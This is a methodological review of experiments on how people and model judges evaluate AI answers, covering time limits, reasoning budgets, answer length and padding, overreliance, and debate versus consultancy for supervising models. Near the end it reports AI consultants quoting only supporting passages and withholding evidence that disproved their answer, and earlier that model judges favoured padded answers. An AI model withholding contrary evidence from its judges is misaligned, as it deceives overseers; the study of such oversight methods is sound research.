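Experimenters can also let judges take as long as they like and log the time. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 people judge AI answers of 42 to 150 words, which would take 10 to 38 seconds to read at the same speed. They acknowledge that their design could not separate the effects of length and reading time, and suggest setting time limits or logging viewing times in future work. Zhou and colleagues timed students in their study of interactive explanations.

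Logged time is useful for finding out whether a format made people work harder, but it is a poor basis for adjusting accuracy scores afterwards. People spend longer on hard items and get more of them wrong, so extra time can look harmful even when it helps. Logged time can also include activity other than checking, such as counting citations, and Si and colleagues found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and reported overwhelming mental load.

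The most informative design is a sweep, in which the experimenter assigns several time limits at random and plots accuracy against time for each format. The figures below are invented:

| Time limit | Prose | Numbered claims |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 60% | 54% |
| 60 seconds | 65% | 66% |
| 120 seconds | 67% | 74% |
| 240 seconds | 68% | 75% |

Prose would lead by 6 points in an experiment with a 30-second limit, and the list would lead by 7 in one with a 120-second limit. Each result would be correct for its own limit. The last two rows show that each format is close to its ceiling by two minutes, so the remaining 7-point gap is not due to a shortage of reading time, though it could still come from the list's extra content.

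Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, found a reversal of this kind, although their study did not involve judges. They tested two systems on financial questions at 14 limits between 250 and 42,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, a single call to the model got 18% right, while a system that planned and verified its work got almost none right because planning used up its tokens. The planning system was ahead from 1,500 tokens upwards, and at the highest limits it led by about 44% to 40%.

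The time people have can also change which differences appear between them. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied how much time participants had and when they could use a language model. Participants generally evaluated sources better when they had enough time. Among those with enough time, people who could use the model throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, while people without it scored 44.3%.

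Time pressure may even change the standard people apply. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants judged whether someone had broken a rule. Those who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the rule's wording than those who had to answer within 4 seconds. A hurried judge of the contract answer might likewise rely less on what clause 11 says and more on what seems fair to the dental practice.

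A sweep of time limits takes more judgements than a single limit, but still a reasonable number. Detecting the invented gap of 67% against 74% takes about 660 independent judgements per cell by the usual standards, or about 5,300 for all eight cells. Kirchner and colleagues collected three times as many.

### When people choose to check

Even with plenty of time, people may decide not to check an AI's answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of getting the answer right. Earlier experiments had often found that explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong answers (overreliance). Some blamed this on cognitive biases. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort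 as doing the task from scratch, so accepting the AI's answer was the sensible way to save effort.

They give the account in words, but it can be written as a rule. A person checks when

*b* · (*p*₁ − *p*₀) > *c*

where *b* is the value of a right verdict, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the chances of a right verdict with and without checking, and *c* is the cost of checking. A format can change both sides of this. A clearer layout lowers *c*, and a layout that exposes errors raises *p*₁.

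They tested the account in five studies with 731 participants in total. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

Seeing the route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no difference in small ones, which are easy to solve alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction in medium-sized mazes but did not find one, and they attributed this to those mazes being too easy.

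Another study gave the same route as a coloured line on the maze or as a list of moves ("left, up, right"). The two versions contain the same information, but readers have to trace the list by hand. People accepted fewer wrong answers with the coloured line, and the list worked no better than showing no route. This fits Larkin and Simon's argument about diagrams. But the comparison was not fully randomised, because the researchers recruited the readers of the list later and compared them with participants from the first study. In an exploratory follow-up, they used blue for the part of a wrong route beyond the wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

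They then varied the benefit by paying participants either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers at 50 cents. As a rough example, if checking raises a person's chance of being right from 80% to 95%, it earns them on average 0.15 cents at the low bonus and 7.5 cents at the high one. At the studies' basic rate of $4 for 20 minutes, they would earn the first amount in less than half a second and the second in about 22 seconds.

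In the final study, participants could give up part of their reward to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for the coloured line than for the list of moves.

If this account is right, effort is part of how a format works, and a format's benefit will depend on the stakes and on how often the AI is right. A format that makes no difference to crowdworkers paid a flat fee might still help a lawyer who is accountable for mistakes.

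The mazes are a favourable case, though, because every wrong route contained a visible error and the researchers deliberately made the explanations perfect. An answer about the cleaning contract that leaves out clause 11 has no visible error, so checking each statement will not reveal the mistake, however little effort it takes. Also, the main measure was overreliance, which does not count right answers that people reject. Zhu and colleagues cite studies in which interventions reduced overreliance without making people better at relying on the AI when they should. Vasconcelos and colleagues did find higher overall accuracy with explanations in the largest mazes, but only in an exploratory analysis.

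*Prompting in the Dark* (2025) uses this account to interpret a study of people labelling text with a language model's help. Participants who saw the model's explanations agreed with its labels more often. On this account, people skip reading and checking a written explanation because it takes a lot of effort. The study did not vary the effort that checking required, so it does not test that interpretation.

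*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a network of users who influence one another. Task difficulty and AI quality affected overreliance most overall, but in the most dangerous range of settings, the effort needed to verify was one of the two dominant factors. Making verification easier did not by itself reduce the harm from overreliance. Letting users see when others verified did more, and led almost all of them to check. These results come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions, but they suggest that experiments with isolated judges may miss part of what determines how much effort people put into checking in an office.

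### Reasoning tokens as a model judge's time

A model judge processes the whole answer before it replies, so a lack of time doesn't leave part of a long answer unread, as it can with a person. Telling a model to hurry may have no effect, since the models tested in *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* took the same time to process a prompt regardless of any mention of time pressure. The nearest equivalent to a time limit is a cap on the tokens that the judge may write before its verdict.

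Zhu and colleagues' small judges gained 30 points from 256 tokens of working, but Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, show that this gain is far from universal. They had 16 small models judge 64,824 answers each, with a limit of either 10 tokens or 8,192. Three of the models always reason at length and could not produce a verdict within 10 tokens, which left 13 to compare. Eight of the 13 did better with the short limit on maths, and eight did better with the long limit on general tasks such as commonsense questions. The long limit raised one model's score from 71% to 95% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

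This is hard to apply to format comparisons for three reasons. The judges saw the reference answer, so on maths they mostly had to match two numbers, and reasoning could add little. The instructions also changed along with the budget: the short-limit prompt told judges to look only at the final answer, while the long-limit prompt told them to reason step by step. Finally, most of the answers were right. On one of the maths sets, the two models that wrote the answers scored 95% and 82%, so a judge that accepted every answer would score about 89%.

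Other studies find that extra reasoning soon stops helping. *PlaylistEval* (2026) tested one judge of video content at four reasoning settings:

| Setting | Output tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 364 | 51.7% |
| Low | 1,035 | 59.2% |
| Medium | 1,447 | 59.5% |
| High | 1,948 | 59.7% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the first step, so judging two formats at different settings would hardly matter above the minimal one.

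Whether more reasoning matters also depends on the judge. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had models grade 200 olympiad proofs against a reference solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human graders on 84% of the proofs at both its default and high reasoning settings, although the high setting cost four times as much. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, more reasoning made a large difference. Grayzel notes that the settings are not comparable between providers, so two judges set to "high" do not use equal effort.

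An experimenter who compares formats with a model judge needs to report how many tokens the judge wrote for each format, not just the token cap. A judge may write more about a longer answer, and may use those tokens to summarise the answer instead of checking it. Running every format at three or four caps takes little effort with a model judge, and shows whether the ranking of formats holds once extra reasoning has stopped helping.

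## What length and detail do on their own

Researchers have also varied the length or detail of answers and recorded how judges responded. Longer explanations helped people in one experiment and misled them in another, probably because the added words served different purposes.

### Three ways to make an answer longer

The simplest way to expand the 120-word prose answer about the cleaning contract to 260 words is padding, which adds no claim, reason or evidence. The writer could restate the question, say twice that the practice may leave after paying, and end with a remark about reading contracts carefully. Or the writer could add reasons, for example that the contract sets no exit fee, or spell out steps that the short answer skipped: the contract is in its fourteenth month, the right to leave began after the twelfth, the overdue invoice suspends that right, payment restores it, and the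 ninety days run from the written notice.

Padding takes time to read and gives a judge nothing to test. An added reason can be tested, but it may be a bad reason. Breaking an explanation into smaller steps adds nothing a careful judge couldn't have worked out, but it saves them that work and can make a faulty step easier to see. An experimenter who simply asks a model for a longer explanation gets an unknown mixture of padding, added reasons and smaller steps.

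Extra length can make judges more trusting, as the highlights did, or better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose judges accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 30 points. If a longer version moves these figures to 80% and 50%, judges accept more answers but the gap stays the same. If it moves them to 80% and 30%, the gap grows to 50 points and judges are better at telling the answers apart. When half the answers are right, accuracy equals 50% plus half the gap, so it stays at 65% in the first case and rises to 75% in the second. The gap is a rough measure, because it has to shrink when judges accept nearly everything, but published figures are often enough to calculate it.

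### Longer explanations and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. Each person saw 40 exam or trivia questions, with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions across the models' whole range of confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

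The researchers varied the explanations' length and stated confidence. The model said that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, at one of three lengths. For long explanations, they gave the model no length instruction, and the median length was between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model. For short ones, they told the model to use as few words as possible, and the medians were 24 to 34 words. The shortest version gave no reasons, only a sentence of about nine words such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

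People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and more confident with short explanations than with none. But longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person rated a random right answer above a random wrong one averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is guessing. By the researchers' statistical test, the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to this ability as if it did.

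All of these scores are low, partly because the researchers assigned the expressions of doubt at random, so "I am not sure" was as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one. People took the wording seriously, which made their ratings less accurate at every length. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, the scores were about 0.59 to 0.60, and the models' own internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78.

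Telling GPT-3.5 to sound unsure could also change the content of its explanations. Asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, it correctly answered that they have the same velocity. But its long, unsure explanation added a false reason to doubt that answer, that the carts might not be moving in the same direction.

These judges also knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they rejected it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They could hardly test a reason, so extra reasons could only affect how convinced they felt. A physicist reading the explanation about the carts might have found the longer version more useful.

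Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed their data, keeping only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than they had been with ordinary explanations. This was a simulation using existing responses, not an experiment in which the wording always matched. Still, a few accurate words about the model's doubts seem to have helped these judges more than another 80 words of reasons.

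Confidence may also stop rising once a text reaches a fairly short length. Maehigashi and Yamada (2025), in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, tested explanations of 50, 100, 300 and 1,000 Japanese characters with people who were choosing a route. People accepted the AI's recommendation more often with explanations of 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but there were no significant differences among 100, 300 and 1,000. Maehigashi and Yamada put the threshold at about 100 characters, or roughly 50 English words. Steyvers and colleagues' short explanations were below that length and their long ones above it, so both studies would fit a curve that rises and then flattens.

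Choosing a route was a matter of preference in this experiment, so there were no wrong answers to reject, and the results concern only people's willingness to accept the AI's advice. Length changed how often people followed that advice but had no effect on their ratings of trust in the AI. An experimenter who relied on trust ratings alone would have missed the effect.

### Right and wrong answers at three lengths

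Friedman and colleagues (2026) reported the effect of length separately for right and wrong answers. Each of the 24 participants judged 15 answers to critical-thinking questions, such as whether a statement depends on a certain assumption. Eight answers were right, and the researchers had planted errors in the other seven. They sorted the answers by word count into short, medium and long thirds. The table shows their estimates converted into acceptance rates.

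| Length of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 75.5% | −4.0 points |
| Medium | 81.1% | 45.8% | 35.3 points |
| Long | 79.5% | 69.3% | 10.2 points |

People couldn't tell right short answers from wrong ones. They did best with medium-length answers, almost entirely because they rejected more of the wrong ones. Friedman and colleagues had predicted this advantage and describe medium length as a potential "sweet spot".

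The sample is too small to establish an effect of length. There were only seven wrong answers across three lengths, or two or three per length, so a single question with an unusually obvious error could produce the whole pattern. The 95% confidence interval for rejecting wrong answers at medium length (36% to 71%) overlaps with the intervals for short (13% to 42%) and long (17% to 49%). Detecting a difference as large as 54% against 31% takes about 70 independent judgements per length. The study had about 56 per length on wrong answers if they were evenly spread. These judgements were not independent, because they came from the same few questions and the same 24 people.

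The 24 participants were enough to show the much larger effect of whether the answer was right. At every length, they judged right answers correctly more often than wrong ones, by 27 to 49 percentage points. Most of them accepted whatever the model concluded.

Friedman and colleagues also did not set the length of each answer, so the type or difficulty of the question may explain differences that look like effects of length. They planted each error in the final yes-or-no conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so a long wrong answer was sound reasoning with a contradiction at the end. One participant noticed that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Real mistakes are often in the reasoning, where additional steps might expose or hide them. Friedman and colleagues suggest a better test, with answers of 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information.

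### Longer evidence on a screen and by voice

Extra length looks more useful when it brings in evidence from outside the model. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) studied a system that answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia. In the study, 525 crowdworkers, 75 in each of seven conditions, each accepted or rejected 40 answers, half of which were right. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

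Some workers heard only the answer and the system's confidence in it, as a percentage. Others also got either one sentence of evidence or the whole passage that contained it, on a screen or read aloud by a synthetic voice. A last group heard a human-written sentence that added information from the passage but was as short as the single sentence of evidence.

| Given with the answer and confidence | On a screen | By voice |
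|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | not tested | 68.1% |
| One sentence | 74.7% | 75.6% |
| Whole passage | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| Dense summary, one sentence | not tested | 71.3% |

When people had to listen, the passage lowered accuracy by about 5 points compared with the sentence, a statistically significant difference. On a screen, the passage raised accuracy by 3 points, but this gain was not significant, so the case that longer evidence helps readers is weaker than the case that it hurts listeners. The passage did significantly better on a screen than by voice. Readers could skip back to the part that mattered or ignore the rest, while listeners had to sit through 30 to 40 seconds of speech. Nearly 65% of listeners thought the passage was too long, and over 85% of readers thought it was the right length.

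The dense summary condition best separates length from content, because it added information without adding words. It scored below the plain sentence and not significantly above confidence alone. More listeners complained about its length, although it took the same time to hear. González and colleagues conclude that density, as well as duration, burdens listeners. The summary's wording also differed from Wikipedia's, so density may not be the only cause.

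Unlike the explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' study, the evidence here helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the passage accepted 30% of wrong answers and, judging from their overall accuracy, about 85% of right ones. People who were given only the confidence figure, which they heard rather than read, accepted 40% of wrong answers and about 76% of right ones. Among listeners, every form of evidence increased acceptance of right answers, but only the single sentence significantly reduced acceptance of wrong ones. The full passage made listeners more willing to accept answers but not reliably better at catching mistakes.

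The difference between the two studies probably comes from what the explanations contained. González and colleagues suggest that their evidence worked because it gave people facts they didn't already have. Steyvers and colleagues' longer explanations only elaborated on the model's own answer. This account is plausible, but the studies differ in many other ways. González and colleagues also removed questions where the system was right but its evidence failed to justify the answer, which makes evidence look more dependable than it would be in use.

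People still made many errors when they had good evidence. Most of the mistakes, 60% to 65%, involved a passage that sounded relevant but did not answer the question. In another 30% to 35%, people were misled by words that appeared in both the question and the evidence. In one case, the system was asked how many teams play in baseball's National League. It answered "30" and quoted a sentence saying that 30 teams play in the National League and American League, with 15 in each. Many people accepted the answer even though the quotation included the correct number, 15.

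### More reasons, good and bad

In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, the psychologists Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) describe a rule of thumb by which people take a long message to be a strong one. They cite an experiment that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1984, in which people who seemed to be following such rules agreed more with a message of nine arguments than with one of three.

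Petty and Cacioppo varied the number of arguments, their quality and how much the issue mattered to the reader. A Japanese summary of the experiment, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality and number of arguments"), explains that participants read a case for introducing a graduation exam, either the following year or in ten years. When the exam was ten years away, the number of arguments changed people's attitudes and the quality did not. When it was a year away, quality changed attitudes and number had no overall effect, though additional arguments made a strong message more persuasive and a weak one less persuasive.

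Extra arguments therefore moved uninvolved readers towards agreement regardless of the arguments' quality, and helped involved readers tell strong cases from weak ones. A crowdworker on a flat fee is more like an uninvolved reader, and a dental practice that will pay for the contract is more like an involved one. If the result carries over to them, an experiment with crowdworkers could find that more reasons increase acceptance whatever their quality, while the practice would examine the reasons and be put off by poor ones.

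Other studies give the pattern mixed support. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people two or six arguments and found that six changed opinions more than two did among those who expected to discuss the topic later. This would agree with Petty and Cacioppo's result if her arguments were reasonably good. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports a later test with three or nine arguments, in which the more involved participants could vote on their own final exam questions. The arguments were of moderate quality, and neither their number nor involvement had a significant main effect. Adding moderate arguments may neither strengthen a case nor discredit it.

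A bigger problem in applying this research to checkability is that an argument can count as strong and still be wrong. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out that Petty and Cacioppo defined strong arguments as those that evoke favourable thoughts in readers. By that definition, a wrong answer with nine convincing reasons would count as a strong message. Whether to introduce a graduation exam also has no correct answer, so the experiment shows when readers respond to what other readers perceive as quality.

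### Finer detail and the time it takes

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) came closer to separating the effects of different kinds of detail. Participants saw rules that supposedly described an alien's food preferences or medical treatment, then answered questions such as whether a recommended meal fitted the rules. Because the rules were about aliens, prior knowledge did not help. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take too long.

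One pair of experiments varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10 lines) and the number of terms in each result. A second pair varied the number of new concepts, and a third varied how often the same conditions reappeared. Each extra line added about 1 second to the response time, and each new concept added about 6 seconds. Going from 2 lines to 10 would therefore add 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five would add about 24 seconds. Repeating conditions made no significant difference.

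Accuracy did not change significantly with any of these. Lage and colleagues had asked people to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think the extra difficulty slowed people down instead of causing errors. If they are right, people would probably have made more errors on the same material under a strict time limit. Whether a long answer makes a judge less accurate or only slower can depend on how the experimenter sets the task.

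Lage and colleagues also compared defining a concept once and referring to it by name with writing out its conditions wherever they applied. People were 8 seconds faster in one setting and 13 seconds faster in the other when the conditions were written out, even though the lines were longer. They suggest that separate definitions may make an explanation harder to scan. An answer that breaks its reasoning into many small numbered steps might slow readers in a similar way if they have to keep looking back at step 2 to understand step 7. But every set of rules in the study was complete and everything needed was on the screen, so the study provides little evidence about detail that distracts from a mistake.

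### Detail that hides a mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested that possibility in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some saw only its predicted price. Others also saw how it reached the price, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom. The researchers showed everyone the same apartments, chosen so that a model with two inputs and a model with eight made the same predictions, with one exception. Any difference between people who saw the workings and people who didn't therefore came from the display.

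The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model greatly overpriced it because it did not account for the small number of bedrooms. The model's workings made this error easy to understand in principle, since the three bathrooms alone added more than a million dollars. But people who saw the workings corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices closer to the national average.

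On ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple model's workings were better at guessing its predictions but did not follow them more closely. Seeing the workings did harm in the rare cases where the model was badly wrong. A test with only ordinary apartments would have missed this, which is another reason to report accuracy on right and wrong answers separately.

The effect did not appear in the third experiment, where participants priced every apartment themselves before they knew that a model was involved, and may have noticed the odd layout while doing so. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the workings had distracted people from the apartment, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the workings did worse again without the message, but there was no significant difference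 with it.

That supports the idea that too much information had hidden the problem, but the message also told people where to look. A system could show such a warning only if it detected that the case was unusual. In the contract example, a model that missed clause 11 would have no basis for warning the practice about its overdue invoice. Asking people for their own estimate first does not depend on this detection, though it takes more of their time. The researchers suggest both measures, along with hiding the model's workings until someone asks for them.

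The study doesn't separate length from content, because the workings added numbers and explanations at the same time. But the answer stayed the same, so the study tests added detail better than asking a language model for a longer explanation would. It also shows that accurate, relevant detail can make people worse at finding a mistake.

### Padding and model judges

None of these experiments with people tested padding alone, meaning extra length with no added information. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested it on model judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. Model judges then compared each padded answer with the unpadded version. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time,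 and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

The 8.7% rate is two failures in 23 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. The gap between GPT-4 and the other two judges is much too large to be chance. All three judges are now several generations old, so their failure rates are no guide to those of current models. The design is still useful because it changes length without adding any new claim, reason or evidence.

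Even so, the test measured which of two answers a judge preferred, and a judge could prefer the padded version of a wrong answer but still reject both versions. Kirchner and colleagues' prover wrote padded solutions for its smallest verifier, which suggests that padding can affect verdicts too, but those solutions differed in more than length.

A test for a current judge would pad both right and wrong answers and ask for a separate verdict on each version. Suppose the judge sees 200 right and 200 wrong answers, and padding changes its verdicts as follows (the figures are invented):

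| | Reject becomes accept | Accept becomes reject | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 right answers | 22 | 6 | +8 points |
| 200 wrong answers | 24 | 8 | +8 points |

This judge accepts more answers when they are padded, but its accuracy on the balanced set has not changed. If acceptance rose only on the wrong answers, padding would have made the judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Each answer is compared with its own padded version, so question difficulty cannot explain the difference, and the experimenter doesn't need the assumptions behind a statistical correction for length. The judge should also see some unpadded answers twice, since model judges can change their verdicts between runs.

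The same procedure would work with people, except that nobody should judge both versions of an answer. It could also test the other ways of lengthening an answer by adding a version with extra reasons and one with finer steps, all at 260 words. Differences between those versions could then come from how hard the words were to read, but not from word count.

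## Fixed budgets for words, quotes and rounds

An experimenter can also control length by giving every format the same budget of words, tokens, quotes or rounds. Much of the research that uses such budgets compares debate, in which two writers argue for opposite answers before a judge, with consultancy, in which one writer argues alone. Budgets remove some differences between formats, but two formats with the same number of words can still give the judge very different evidence.

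### Caps, targets and truncation

A cap is a maximum length that the writer knows in advance. It makes two formats equally long only if it binds for both, meaning that both writers would otherwise have gone over it. In the cleaning contract example, the model wrote 120 words of prose or 260 words of numbered claims when nobody limited it. Different caps would change these lengths as follows:

| Cap | Prose | Numbered claims | Remaining difference |
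|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words | 120 | 260 | 140 words |
| 200 words | 120 | 200 | 80 words |
| 100 words | 100 | 100 | none |

With the 300-word cap, a paper could truthfully report that both formats had the same limit, even though one answer was more than twice as long as the other. With the 200-word cap, only the list has to omit content.

Even when a word cap limits both formats, a list can have less room for content than a paragraph, because its labels and numbering take up words. Suppose the cap is 150 words and the list makes five claims, each labelled "Claim 1", "Evidence" and "from clause 9" or similar. At six words per claim, the labels take 30 words and leave 120 for content, 20% less than the paragraph has. If each reason takes 25 words, the paragraph has room for six reasons and the list for fewer than five. Judges who do worse with the list may do so because it left out reasons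 that the paragraph had room for.

The experimenter could instead allow 150 words of content and leave the labels out of the count. The list would then be 180 words long, and a judge with a fixed amount of time would have 20% more to read. Counting only content makes sense for isolating the effect of structure, but if the aim is to find the format that makes the best use of a reader's time, it makes sense to count every word. A cap in tokens also counts brackets, tags and other markup that a human reader may never see.

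Answers written to a target length still vary in length. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked models for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. GPT-4-Turbo stayed fairly close to the request, but Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote 70 words too many. The researchers settled on asking for 100 words and rejecting any argument outside the range of 70 to 150, which still allows one argument to be twice as long as another.

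Khan and colleagues needed to limit the length of arguments because their model judges favoured long ones. In a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo, debaters became more persuasive as the requested length rose. The researchers had also tried having a second model criticise each argument before the debater revised it. The revised arguments won more often but were also much longer, so the researchers could not tell whether the arguments were any better.

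Truncation cuts a finished text at the limit, which gives exact lengths but loses whatever comes last. The numbered contract answer uses about 52 words per claim, so cutting it at 150 words would remove the fourth claim, that the overdue invoice blocks the right to leave. The judge would see true statements about notice and nothing to suggest that the practice has to pay first. A model given the limit in advance would probably have kept the invoice and dropped something else. Truncated answers therefore provide little evidence about how well a format works when the writer plans for a short length.

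### Debates with and without access to the text

Several debate experiments use QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates on these questions, and neither significantly improved judges' accuracy. The judges could also look at the text for 90 seconds.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that the judges in Parrish and colleagues' study may have learned more from skimming the text than from the debaters. A rough calculation supports this. At 240 words a minute, a judge could read 360 words in 90 seconds, or about 7% of a story of the length Michael and colleagues used. Debaters in their own study revealed 3.5% of the story on average. Michael and colleagues also point out that Parrish and colleagues' debaters faced at most one refutation,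 so they had less reason to make claims they could defend.

In each debate run by Michael and colleagues, two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, including 12 members of New York University's debate team.

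A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. A consultant could write up to 1,500, including up to 500 of quotation, so that a round had the same maximum in both formats. The researchers chose these limits after a pilot in which writers did not always use longer limits and sometimes struggled to make a complete argument within shorter ones. The judge decided when to stop, and each extra round slightly reduced the judge's score.

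Accuracy was 84% with human debate and 74% with human consultancy, a statistically significant difference. When GPT-4 wrote the arguments, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, which was not a significant difference. The averages below show how much of the budget each format used.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
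| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Characters per round (limit 1,500) | 1,319 | 1,004 | 1,188 | 926 |
| New quotation per round (limit 500) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Bits gained per round | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

No format reached its limit on average, so the caps did not equalise the text. Human debates contained 31% more text per round than human consultancies but 10% less new quotation. Debaters' own argument therefore came to about 960 characters per round, compared with about 600 for a consultant.

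Michael and colleagues describe debate as more efficient because the debates were 68% as long as the consultancies. That figure matches the ratio of average rounds, 2.7 to 4.0. Multiplying average rounds by average characters per round gives about 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy, so the debates were about 89% as long in characters. This is approximate because longer sessions may have had shorter rounds. The difference in quoted text was larger, with debates using about 61% as much as consultancies.

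Judges chose the number of rounds, so it was not really a budget either. A judge who is already convinced stops early, so a short session can result from a clear argument as well as influence the verdict. Stopping early also contributed to some wrong verdicts. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they had decided after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

### Bits per round

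To measure how much a judge learned, Michael and colleagues asked for the judge's probability that each answer was right, at the start and at the end. The information gained in a session is

log₂(*p*ₑ / *p*ₛ)

where *p*ₛ and *p*ₑ are the probabilities that the judge gave to the right answer at the start and at the end. A judge who starts at 50% and ends at 90% gains 0.85 bits. A judge who ends at 10% loses 2.32 bits, so a confident mistake cancels almost three confident successes.

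Overconfidence explains how consultancy could produce 74% accuracy and almost no information. Suppose every judge starts at 50% and ends 90% confident in one of the answers. If 74% of them are right, the average gain is 0.024 bits per session. If 84% are right, it is 0.34 bits, about 14 times as much. If the judges who were right 74% of the time had been only 74% confident, they would have gained 0.17 bits.

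Bits per round therefore combine accuracy, confidence and the number of rounds. Michael and colleagues found that judges were overconfident in consultancies, and in all four formats when they reported confidence of 90% or more. Bits per round suit an experimenter who wants to know whether judges can rely on their own confidence. The ninefold difference between debate and consultancy does not show that debates contained nine times as much evidence.

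The researchers acknowledge that they did not control the conditions perfectly. They began collecting debates in February 2023, developed consultancy in June and added GPT-4 in July, and the participants changed over those months. When regular feedback sessions began, the participants already had plenty of practice with human debates but were still getting used to consultancies. Some debates also shared a story or a question, so they were not fully independent. The difference between human debate and consultancy remained significant after the researchers adjusted for who was judging, but only just (p = 0.049).

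### Word limits with verified quotes

Khan and colleagues used the same kind of question but had language models write the arguments, and fixed the number of rounds at three. Each debater could write 150 words per argument and each consultant 300, so a transcript in either format had at most 900 words of argument. A program marked quotations that exactly matched the story as verified, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

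| | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%. In the main test with people, 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. Letting the judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to their accuracy in debates.

The researchers did not at first match the total word counts of debate and consultancy. In an early round of testing with people, they compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. In the next round, they doubled the consultant's allowance to check whether debate had won because its transcripts were longer. Debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both, and human accuracy in debates with GPT-4 models stayed between 86% and 92% throughout. Total length therefore probably does not explain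 debate's advantage with human judges. But the experiments used different questions, prompts and models, so they are weaker evidence about how length affects accuracy within debates.

Khan and colleagues then read all 161 cases in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. The consultant typically quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that disproved it. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but when they got none, they could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed.

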